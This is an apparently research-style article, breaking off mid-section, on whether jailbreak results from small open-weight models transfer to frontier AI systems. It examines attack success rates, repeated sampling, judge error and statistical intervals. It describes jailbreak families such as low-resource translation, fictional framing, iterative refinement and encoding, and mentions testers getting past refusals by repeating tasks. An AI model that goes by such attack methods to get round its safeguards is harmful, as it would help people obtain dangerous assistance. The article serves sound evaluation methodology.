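# Do jailbreak results from mid-tier open-weight models carry over to frontier AI systems?

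## What is being compared, and what would it mean for a result to transfer?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI language model to comply with a request its developer trained it or set it up to refuse, such as a request for help with weapons or fraud. The research literature on jailbreaks is large, but in much of it researchers test only a handful of fairly small models that anyone can download, on tens or hundreds of requests. Readers often assume the results apply to AI systems in general, including the far more capable ones that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer to the public.

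Suppose a museum tells its quiz assistant never to reveal the answer to the day's riddle. A visitor asks for the answer and the assistant declines, which is a refusal. Another visitor asks in a roundabout way and gets the answer, which is a successful jailbreak. A third gets a wrong answer instead of a refusal. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether this counts as a jailbreak. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, that a study counts as successful jailbreaks. If five of twenty visitors succeed, the ASR is 25%.

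Published jailbreak tests have the same three parts, which the benchmark paper *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* lists as a set of forbidden prompts, a model that responds to them, and a method for scoring the responses. The scoring is nearly always automated. According to Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, the scorer is either a classifier trained for the task or a general chat model told to grade the responses, and researchers rarely check the scorer.

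### Models and systems

A language model's parameters, usually billions of numbers adjusted during training, determine how it responds. Safety training changes these parameters so that the model refuses harmful requests. A developer can also add deployed safeguards, which are protections outside the parameters, such as classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

Who holds a model's parameters makes a large difference. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, calls a model open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify its parameters, and closed-weight if the parameters stay private and users reach the model only through interfaces the developer controls. A mid-tier model is much less capable than the best models of its time. In jailbreak papers it is usually an open-weight model with about 3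 to 70 billion parameters. A frontier system is one of the most capable models of its time as deployed to users, including any filters and monitoring the developer runs around it.

Papers use "frontier" more loosely than this. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) reports attacks on four "frontier" models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The two GPT models were about three years old or older when the paper came out.

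### Why researchers test small open-weight models

Cost is the most obvious reason studies leave out closed frontier models. Users of a closed model pay for every response, and a careful study can need a great many. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), which runs many variants of each attack, excludes these models because testing every variant "would require substantial API expenditure" (an API is the paid interface through which programs query a model). The main experiment in Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* (2026) drew 30,000 responses for each of 400 harmful requests on two of the models, or 12 million responses per model. Biroli cites limited computing capacity as a reason for using open-weight models "of intermediate size", and adds that the terms of service of the closed models forbid this kind of experiment.

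Open weights also make a study easier to repeat, because downloaded weights don't change. A provider can alter or withdraw a closed model, leaving later researchers with nothing to check the result against. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) also switches off random sampling, so that the same input should produce the same response.

Some research needs access to a model's internals, which nobody outside the developer has when the model is closed. The same study chose open-weight models partly because several of its attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker can read the model's parameters and uses them to work out how to change an input. Biroli measures the model's internal activity while it responds and looks for a direction in that activity that separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

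A study may also test small models because people use them. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tests models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on the ground that organisations with few resources most commonly deploy models of this size. Its results are useful for that purpose without transferring to other models. Transfer becomes a question when a study picks a small model for convenience and readers treat it as a stand-in for another system.

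### Mid-tier does not mean open-weight

Because most of the small models in these papers are open-weight, it is easy to treat the two labels as one. In 2026 they are far apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Some of its scores as of May 2026:

| Model | Released | Weights | ECI |
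|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | July 2024 | open | 115.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | open | 119.5 |
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | closed | 126.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | open | 127.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | open | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | closed | 159.4 |

The gap between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro is about 8 points, while the gap between Kimi K2.6 and Llama 3.1-8B, both open-weight models, is about 36. Llama 3.1-8B's score is uncertain (its interval runs from about 105 to 121), but even the upper end is some 30 points below Kimi K2.6. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* counts the June 2023 GPT-4 as a frontier model, but that model scores 121.8, below the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

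The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated that the lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one when the data did not show the closed one to be significantly better. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones.

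The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) July comparison covers only offensive cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight GLM-5.2 of June 2026 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different measure and found that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier.

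A lag of a few months can still mean a wide gap in performance. Also in July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* compared Kimi K3, a newer model from the maker of Kimi K2.6, with leading US models (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and the US models 76.2% on a benchmark where models try to turn known browser flaws into working exploits.

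All these figures, including "four to seven months behind", measure capability, not resistance to jailbreaks. AISI met few refusals from the open-weight models it tested, and got past the occasional ones from DeepSeek V4-Pro by repeating the task. In the Kimi K3 comparison, the closed US models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off so that the testers could see what the models themselves could do. The public uses these models as part of a system with those safeguards on.

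The models tested in jailbreak papers have stayed small, and many are old. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (October 2026) uses five open-weight targets from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It also tests three closed models, but each comes from its developer's line of smaller models, so a closed model is not necessarily a frontier model. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* includes two larger models for comparison, with 12 and 14 billion parameters. By contrast, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the commentator thezvi in *On Kimi K3*, which is 350 times as many as the small Llama in the table. *SoK* (2026) compares 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and warns that benchmarks with few target models risk "outdated or incomplete insights" because developers keep releasing models with stronger safety mechanisms.

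Size alone does not make a model outdated. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A new 30-billion-parameter model may therefore be about as capable as the frontier models of a year ago, but a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 is not.

### Six things that might transfer

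Researchers find an attack on one model, called the source model, and then try it on another, called the target model. A claim that a result "transfers" from a mid-tier source to a frontier target could be about a particular prompt, an attack method, a ranking of attacks, a success rate, an explanation of why attacks work, or the effect of a defence. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

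To test whether a particular prompt transfers, a researcher sends it unchanged to the target. A single success on a frontier system shows that the system has a vulnerability, but not how many other prompts would work or how often this one would work again. If the prompt fails, the method that produced it may still generate another that works.

*Diagnose Before You Refine* tests attack methods by running each one afresh on the new target. Each method queries the target directly and adapts to the replies, and the comparison covers the first ten queries. The procedure carries over, but the prompts it produces may look nothing like those that worked on other models. If an attack needs to read the target's parameters, an outsider cannot run it on a closed model and can only reuse prompts that it produced on another model. For such attacks, published evidence about frontier systems will therefore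 nearly always concern transferred prompts.

A ranking of attacks is a weaker claim than their success rates, and it can transfer even when the rates do not. For example, two attacks might succeed on 80% and 40% of requests on a small model, but on only 8% and 4% on a frontier system. But rankings can also change when the model stays the same. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and found that two of the attacks swapped places when they changed the number and arrangement of attempts. If the order of two attacks depends on the test procedure, there is little reason to expect it to hold on a different system tested under another procedure.

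Headlines usually carry over the attack success rate (ASR), which is the result that requires the most evidence to transfer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats an ASR as an estimate of a real-world quantity, the estimand, and argues that this quantity has to be defined by a threat model, which is an account of who is attacking, what they can do and what they are after. An ASR from a downloaded 8-billion-parameter model estimates how often attacks succeed against that model under those conditions. How often they succeed against a frontier system, with filters running and an attacker who cannot see the parameters, is a different quantity, and a larger sample from the small model does not help estimate it.

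Explanations might travel further than rates. Biroli studied attacks that keep trying until one of many attempts gets through, and proposed a simple law for the chance *p* that a single response is unsafe:

*p* = min(1, e^(−α − η/*T*))

Here α is the model's baseline resistance to a given request, η is an additional barrier that differs between variations of the request, and *T* is the temperature, which controls how random the responses are. Five numbers per model describe how α and η vary across requests. The same form fitted all five models Biroli tested, which had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, but the numbers differed from model to model. Most of Gemma-2-9B's resistance came from α, which had a mean of 2.68. For Llama-3.1-8B the mean was only 0.47, and most of the resistance came from η. Biroli did not test a frontier system. Even if the law holds for one, someone would have to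 measure that system's five numbers before predicting any rate.

The effect of a defence is the change in ASR when it is added. In Biroli's results, for example, the mean of α for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.56 to 2.14 with the fine-tuning that turns the raw model into a chat model, which is good evidence that fine-tuning raised this model's resistance to this family of attacks. How much the same training would add to another system depends on the defences that system already has. Monitoring, classifiers and account bans require control over access to the model, as AISI points out, so a study on downloaded weights will usually test a defence without them. A new defence that halves the ASR on an unprotected 7-billion-parameter model may stop only the attacks that a provider's classifiers already catch, or it may also stop the ones they miss. Finding out requires testing it with the classifiers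 on.

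## What does an attack success rate actually measure?

An attack can score very differently on the same model, depending on the harmful requests a study uses, the number of attempts it allows and the judge it relies on. *Comparison requires valid measurement* explains when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. It first separates a result from the claims people base on it. If attack A succeeds on 65% of the requests in a test and attack B on 40%, A did better in that test. Calling A the better attack is also a claim about requests and responses that nobody tested, and the two percentages are only evidence for that claim.

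The paper compares attack success rates to survival rates in drug trials. If 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one, the new drug may well be better. But if the 65% is survival after two years and the 40% is survival after three, the comparison is worthless, however many patients are enrolled. Jailbreak researchers make mismatched comparisons like this quite often, and readers can easily miss them because both numbers are called attack success rates.

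### The quantity behind the rate

An attack success rate (ASR) estimates the probability that an attack succeeds on a harmful request. To define that probability, a study has to specify success criteria, a distribution of requests, and the attack conditions. The success criteria define which responses count as undesirable. The distribution determines which harmful requests matter and how often each comes up. The attack conditions cover the rest, such as whether the attacker can read the model's parameters, how many responses they may draw, and whether they developed the attack on this model or another. Changing any of the three changes which probability is being estimated, even if the model stays the same.

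An experiment substitutes a judge for the success criteria and a list of perhaps 50 or 100 requests for the distribution. *Comparison requires valid measurement* therefore gives two conditions that together make two ASRs comparable. The two estimands must be quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each ASR must measure its own estimand accurately (measurement validity).

### One attempt or hundreds

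Most studies count successes by request rather than by attempt. When a study allows several attempts per request, it usually counts the request as a success if any attempt works. Two studies can therefore both report an "attack success rate" even though one allows a single attempt per request and the other allows many, which makes the attacker's task much easier.

The paper's main example of a failure of conceptual coherence is a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. On Llama 2-13B, they reported an ASR of 89% for their own method, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, and 31% for an established attack, which uses the model's parameters to optimise a string of characters added to the request. But they judged the established attack on one response per request. For their own method, they generated eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392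 per request, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. So the 31% estimates how often a single response succeeds, and the 89% estimates, roughly, how often at least one of 392 does.

Simple probability shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at a given request succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent and *p* stays the same, all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

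P(success within *K* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 90 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

ASR rises from left to right across a row only because the attack gets more attempts. The number of attempts also changes how far apart two models seem to be. If an attack has a 10% chance of success per attempt on a weak model and a 1% chance on a strong one, the weak model's ASR is ten times as high with one attempt, but less than twice as high with 90 attempts.

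To measure how reliable an attack is, some researchers use the opposite rule. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as a success only if all *k* attempts work, which has probability *p*^*k*. Over five attempts, an attack that works 80% of the time would score above 99.9% under the usual rule and 33% under this one.

The formula is hard to apply to published results because a study reports an average over many requests, and some requests are easier than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats each request's chance of success as a separate unknown. Suppose the average chance of success on a single attempt is 1%. If every request has a 1% chance, 90 attempts at each will succeed on about 60% of the requests. If half the requests have a 2% chance and the other half have none, 90 attempts at each will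 succeed on about 42%. If one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, the ASR stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes. A single-attempt ASR of 1% is therefore not enough to determine how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

This also helps explain an experiment in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, which sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. The single-response ASR stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success rose as the settings made responses more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from almost zero to slightly more. Over dozens of attempts, even a slight chance often produces at least one success.

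Repeating a request can often succeed even without a jailbreak. In the same paper, the researchers sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2-7B 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The requests came from an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues. In that study, the best method reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their results are not strictly comparable. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. When they sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2-7B once each, none succeeded. When they sent each request 100 times, a model judge counted 50% of the requests as successes, and a person's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. An attack that is allowed 100 responses should therefore be compared with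 the plain request sent 100 times.

Nguyen and colleagues' reversed ranking, mentioned earlier, also came from changing how many attempts each attack got. On Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while one that wraps the request in a fictional scenario scored 32% with one response. When the researchers cut the rewriting attack to one search and gave the fictional attack five responses, the rewriting attack scored 16% and the fictional attack scored 66%.

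The formula explains much of this. If one search succeeds on 16% of requests, five independent searches would succeed on about 58%, not far from the original 64%. For the fictional attack, a 32% chance per response would give about 85% over five responses. The measured 66% is lower, as one would expect if some requests are much harder than others. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the full experiment, and for the rewriting attack they changed the number of searches and the number of responses together, so the exact size of the swing means little, but neither ordering of the attacks is the "true" one.

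### Attacks that learn from their failures

Many attacks are adaptive, which means they use the model's replies to decide what to try next. The attempts are then no longer independent, and *p* changes from one to the next. The formula needs a separate chance for each attempt, where *p*₂ is the chance that the second attempt succeeds given that the first failed, *p*₃ the chance that the third succeeds given that the first two failed, and so on:

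P(success within *K* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₖ)

The attack does better than the simple formula predicts if refusals give it useful information, which raises these chances, and worse if it keeps refining an idea that won't work, which lowers them.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* tests an attack of this type, in which a second model refines the prompt over several rounds. Its strongest version succeeded on 24% of 100 requests to Mistral-7B with one round and on 69% with three. Three independent attempts at 24% each would give 56%, or less if some requests are harder than others. Refining the prompt between rounds therefore does seem to have helped, though one run on 100 requests is thin evidence. How much refinement helps presumably depends on what the target's replies reveal. The attack's success rate after one round on a frontier system would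 therefore not be enough to predict its rate after twenty, even with a full set of results from Mistral-7B.

### Which version of the attack?

Most attacks also have settings, such as the template for the prompt or the number of examples it contains, and papers often report only one combination or the best of a few. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes two measures of what such a number leaves out. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) shows how far the best variant is above the average one:

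VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is 0 if all variants do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds. The paper applies both measures to two attack families, using 100 requests and the same judge throughout:

| Attack family | Model | Best | Mean | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative refinement, 9 variants | Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
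| Iterative refinement, 9 variants | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Encoding, 36 variants | Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Encoding, 36 variants | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Encoding, 36 variants | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The encoding attack on Mistral-7B has 36 variants, and someone could honestly report any of three success rates for it. An attacker who picks a variant at random would get about 16%, one who already knows the best variant would get 81%, and one who tries all 36 would get 100%.

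The union figures partly reflect more attempts, since trying 36 variants means making 36 attempts. The paper has no control in which the best variant gets 36 attempts, so some of the rise from 81% to 100% might come from repetition alone.

In the detailed results, the variant that scored 81% on Mistral-7B scored 37% on Qwen3-0.6B and 1% on Llama-3.1-8B, where other variants reached 17%. All three are small open-weight models. If the best settings for one model can fail almost completely on another of similar size, a low score for those settings on a frontier system would be weak evidence about the attack family as a whole. A researcher would need to tune the attack again for each target, within a stated budget, before comparing the results.

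### Are the requests really harmful?

Even when two studies set out to measure the same thing, they can measure it poorly, partly because of the test requests they use. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Sent once without any attack, these requests counted as successes 31% of the time on Llama 2-7B and 52% on Vicuna-7B, and 80% or more in some categories.

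*Comparison requires valid measurement* finds that a model could answer many of the requests without violating any reasonable reading of those policies. One such request asks how subscriptions to adult websites work. The paper also checks the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. Complying with one would clearly violate the policy, seven are borderline, and two are plainly fine. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they treated as notable because OpenAI explicitly prohibits such uses. Answering a permitted question is not a safety failure, so a high ASR on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

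The choice of requests also affects comparisons between types of harm. If the hate speech requests are blunt and the fraud requests are subtle, a model may refuse more of the hate speech requests without having better protection against hate speech. Test sets rarely adjust for this difference in difficulty. Comparing the two rates would make more sense if each set of requests reflected what real users send, but most sets contain what their makers thought of.

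### How much depends on the judge

Nguyen and colleagues ran the most direct test of the judge's influence. They tried eight attacks with 50 harmful requests on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, and scored each attack in three ways. Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. A classifier trained on human preferences gives each response a risk score. The third judge is a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which follows the scoring instructions of the StrongREJECT benchmark. It checks whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is.

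One of the attacks translates the request into languages for which models have little training data. Across the 150 combinations of request and model, its success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the model judge. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna-7B to see why. In 31 of them, the model had just translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, but it doesn't help anyone do harm.

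The model judge isn't always the strictest. It gave the fictional-scenario attack a success rate of 37.3% and an attack based on persuasion 52.7%, while the classifier gave them 0% and 6.7%. The model judge isn't a gold standard, since nobody checked its decisions against human labels in this experiment. The judge, Qwen3-30B, also rewrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which it then scored highest. The true rate for the translation attack may therefore not be exactly 2.7%, but the 31 translated requests are enough to rule out anything near 96%.

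Changing the judge can reverse which model looks safer, as well as which attack looks stronger. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose attack had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### Judge error on a robust system

Suppose now that the success criteria are clear and the judge is merely imperfect. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false-positive rate is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be:

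measured ASR = sensitivity × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α)

A hypothetical judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. On a weak model with a true attack success rate of 40%, it counts 36 percentage points of real successes and 3 points of false ones, for a measured rate of 39%. The judge looks accurate because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. On a robust system with a true rate of 1%, it counts 0.9 points of real successes and 4.95 points of false ones, for a measured rate of about 5.9%, almost six times the true rate. The measured rates differ by less than sevenfold, although the true rates differ 40-fold.

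In this example, about 85% of the robust system's measured successes are errors. A system that never complied with a harmful request would still score 5%. A judge that is accurate enough for a weak model can therefore make a robust one look much worse than it is, and validating the judge on the weak model will not reveal the problem.

These error rates are realistic, and perhaps generous. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels. The best judge had a false-positive rate of 5.8% on one set of 400 responses and 3.9% on another set of 330. The first set comes from the team that built this judge, but the judge also performed best on the second. Another judge agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the second set, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were real successes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel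 and colleagues, 2026) also reports that its model judges tended to classify safe responses as unsafe.

A judge may also make different errors on different models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Because the mix of misses and false alarms differs, the measured rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. To validate a judge, researchers therefore need its rates of both misses and false alarms for each model and each attack they compare, not just its overall accuracy.

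The more attempts an attack makes, the more a judge's false positives can inflate its ASR. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with 50 independent attempts per request, a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as successes even if every attempt failed. The formula is the same as before, with judge errors in place of jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) presents evidence that this happens in practice. In one comparison on Gemma-3-1B, an attack that samples many responses had the highest ASR of the attacks tested before a correction for false positives, and the lowest after it.

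That paper's headline finding, that judges do little better than chance, needs more caution. People labelled only responses that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out all the easy refusals, so the near-chance accuracy applies only to the hard cases that remained. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of those responses that people found harmful, and the size of its correction depends on that share.

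If the error rates are known, the formula can also run backwards:

α = (measured ASR − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

*Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026) applies this correction to a spoken attack on Qwen2-Audio. The judge missed 13 of 99 real successes and wrongly counted 2 of 21 failures as successes. Correcting for these error rates raises a measured ASR of 76.7% to about 87%, so judge error can also make an attack on a weak model look less successful than it was.

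On a robust system, a small error in the judge's estimated false-positive rate can change the corrected result a lot. With the hypothetical judge, the correction turns a measured 5.85% into the true rate of 1%. But if the researchers had estimated the false-positive rate at 3% instead of 5%, they would get 3.3%, and at 7% they would get a negative number. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of their assignments, uses the same kind of correction only to check how much its results might change, and keeps the uncorrected estimates as its main results.

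Subtracting one rate from another is safer than dividing them. Maple and colleagues report the difference between a model's rate of safe responses with and without attacks. If the judge has the same error rates in both conditions, the false positives cancel, and with the hypothetical judge the measured difference is 85% of the true one. But attacks can change the style of the responses as well as their content, so the judge's error rates may differ between the two conditions.

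When attacks on a system rarely succeed, the best way to correct an overstated success rate is to have people read the responses the judge flags. In a test with 1,000 requests, one response each and a true success rate of 1%, the hypothetical judge would flag about 59 responses, of which 9 would be real successes. Reading them would take an afternoon. It would remove nearly all of the overstatement and show how harmful the nine successes were. To have a chance of finding the tenth success, which the judge missed, someone would also have to read a sample of the responses it passed as safe.

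## How much can a few models and a few dozen prompts show?

Even with a perfect judge, a jailbreak study's result has a margin of error, because the study tests only some of the possible requests on only some of the models. The size of that margin depends on what the researchers want to draw conclusions about. Many papers never calculate it. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

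*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) reports statistics in enough detail for a reader to redo them. The study tested seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on the same 250 prompts, 50 from each of five attack families: direct requests, role play, hypothetical framing, instruction override and obfuscation. Each model gave one response per prompt, for a total of 1,750.

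| Model | ASR, main judge | Fully harmful only | ASR, keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 8.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 20.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2% | 1.6% | 16.8% |
| All seven | 29.1% | 2.6% | 27.0% |

The main judge is Phi-4-14B, which is also one of the seven targets. It reads the first 500 characters of a response and counts the attack as a success if it judges them harmful or partly harmful. Nobody has validated its verdicts against human labels, and in a preliminary check a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did. Niloy and Rahaman therefore call their headline figures provisional.

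An initial keyword-matching judge also treated very short responses as refusals. Under that judge, Llama-3.1-8B looked far more vulnerable than its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, with success rates of 40.8% and 16.8%. The gap is about six standard errors, so a significance test would have found it highly significant. But the judge's list of refusal phrases contained only straight apostrophes, and 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's 102 "successes" were refusals with curly ones. The judge also counted many garbled responses as successes. Under the main judge, the two models score 18.4% and 17.2%, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.73). A significance test accounts only for sampling error, so a larger sample would have made the false gap look even more certain.

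Sampling error is a separate problem from judge error, so it helps to take the main judge's verdicts at face value for now.

### Two samples, not one

The main judge counted 509 of the 1,750 responses (29.1%) as successes. If these were 1,750 independent draws from a single pool, the standard error would be √(0.291 × 0.709 / 1,750), or about 1.1 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would be narrow, at 29.1% plus or minus about 2 points.

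But the study samples both prompts and models, and it includes only seven models. Asking seven people 250 questions each can show a lot about those seven, but it is still a survey of seven people, not 1,750. The interval of plus or minus 2 points describes at best how these seven models would do on average on more prompts like these. It may be too narrow even for that, because all the models received the same 250 prompts, and a prompt that works on one may tend to work on others.

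Some jailbreak prompts succeed far more often than others. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted a statistical model to its jailbreak results and estimated how much prompts vary after allowing for the target, the type of attack and other factors. The standard deviation was 1.92 on the log-odds scale, so a prompt one standard deviation easier than average has almost seven times the odds of success. If an average prompt works 10% of the time, one that much easier works 43% of the time, and one that much harder works 1.6% of the time. With a few dozen prompts, the result can therefore change considerably depending on which prompts happen to be chosen.

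The overall success rate also depends on which attack families a study includes. In Niloy and Rahaman's study, hypothetical framing succeeded 53.4% of the time and obfuscation 62.3%, while the other three families succeeded between 7.7% and 14.0% of the time. The overall rate would have been about 10% with only those three families and about 58% with only the first two. The reported 29.1% is an average over five families that the researchers chose and weighted equally, and no confidence interval accounts for that choice.

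Psychologists have long known the mistake of treating a sample as if it were the whole population, which they call the fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment in which two experimenters each pick a fixed set of nouns and verbs, test many people on them, and get statistically significant results in opposite directions. Each result may well hold for the words tested, and testing more people would only confirm it, but neither result supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general. Jailbreak researchers can make the same mistake with models when they test seven thoroughly and then draw a conclusion about LLMs in general.

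### What would an eighth model score?

The seven rates can also give a prediction interval, a range expected to contain the result for one new model. The calculation works better on log-odds than on percentages, because on the percentage scale the interval would start at about −11%, and a success rate can't be negative. The log-odds of a rate *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50%, negative below that and positive above.

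For the seven models, in the order of the table, the log-odds are 0.49, −0.81, −0.89, −1.05, −1.39, −1.49 and −1.57. Their mean is −0.957 and their standard deviation is 0.704. For seven values, the 95% multiplier from the *t* distribution is 2.447. The interval for an eighth model is then:

−0.957 ± 2.447 × 0.704 × √(1 + 1/7) = −0.957 ± 1.841

It runs from −2.798 to 0.884, or from about 6% to 71% once converted back into rates. Under the square root, the 1 stands for the new model's own departure from the average, and the 1/7 for the uncertainty about where the average lies. Without the 1, the same formula gives an interval for the typical model of this kind:

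| What the interval is meant to cover | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Average of these seven models, treating all responses as independent | 27% to 31% |
| The typical model of this kind | 17% to 42% |
| One further model of this kind | 6% to 71% |

A reader who wants to know about some other small model needs the last row, and most papers print something like the first.

Seven values are too few to check whether log-odds follow the bell curve that the formula assumes, and Mistral-7B's value is well above the others. If Niloy and Rahaman had left it out, the other six models would have given a prediction interval of about 11% to 43%, and Mistral-7B, at 62%, would have fallen outside it.

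More prompts would hardly have narrowed the interval. With 250 prompts per model, chance accounts for only about 4% of the variance between the seven models' log-odds, and the rest reflects differences between the models. With unlimited prompts of the same kind, the interval would still run from about 6% to 70%. Researchers would have to test more models to narrow it much.

The seven models aren't fully independent either. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that developers train on similar data, and that some newer models learn from text that older ones generated. Three of the seven also come from Meta. Averaging the log-odds of those three leaves one result for each of five developers, and widens the interval for a model from a sixth developer to about 4% to 82%.

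Obfuscation and hypothetical framing have similar overall success rates, but the rate for hypothetical framing varies much more across the seven models. Obfuscation succeeded between 56% and 72% of the time on each model, a spread no wider than chance alone could produce with 50 prompts per model. Hypothetical framing ranged from 18% on Llama-3-8B to 94% on Mistral-7B. For an eighth model, the same calculation gives an interval of 48% to 75% for obfuscation and 2% to 99% for hypothetical framing. So the study supports a rough prediction for obfuscation on another small open-weight model, at least under this judge. The judge rated only 7.1% of the obfuscation responses as fully harmful, and its leniency towards partly harmful ones may account for some of the uniformity.

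All of these intervals apply only if the new model comes from the same population as the first seven. Those are open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters, which Niloy and Rahaman ran without a provider's safeguards. A frontier system comes from a different population, so the interval of 6% to 71% is not a cautious estimate of its rate, which could fall below, inside or above that range.

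### Models as a random factor

A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel or mixed-effects model, is a statistical model that handles both samples at once. (It is unrelated to the language models under test.) A simple version for a jailbreak study would be:

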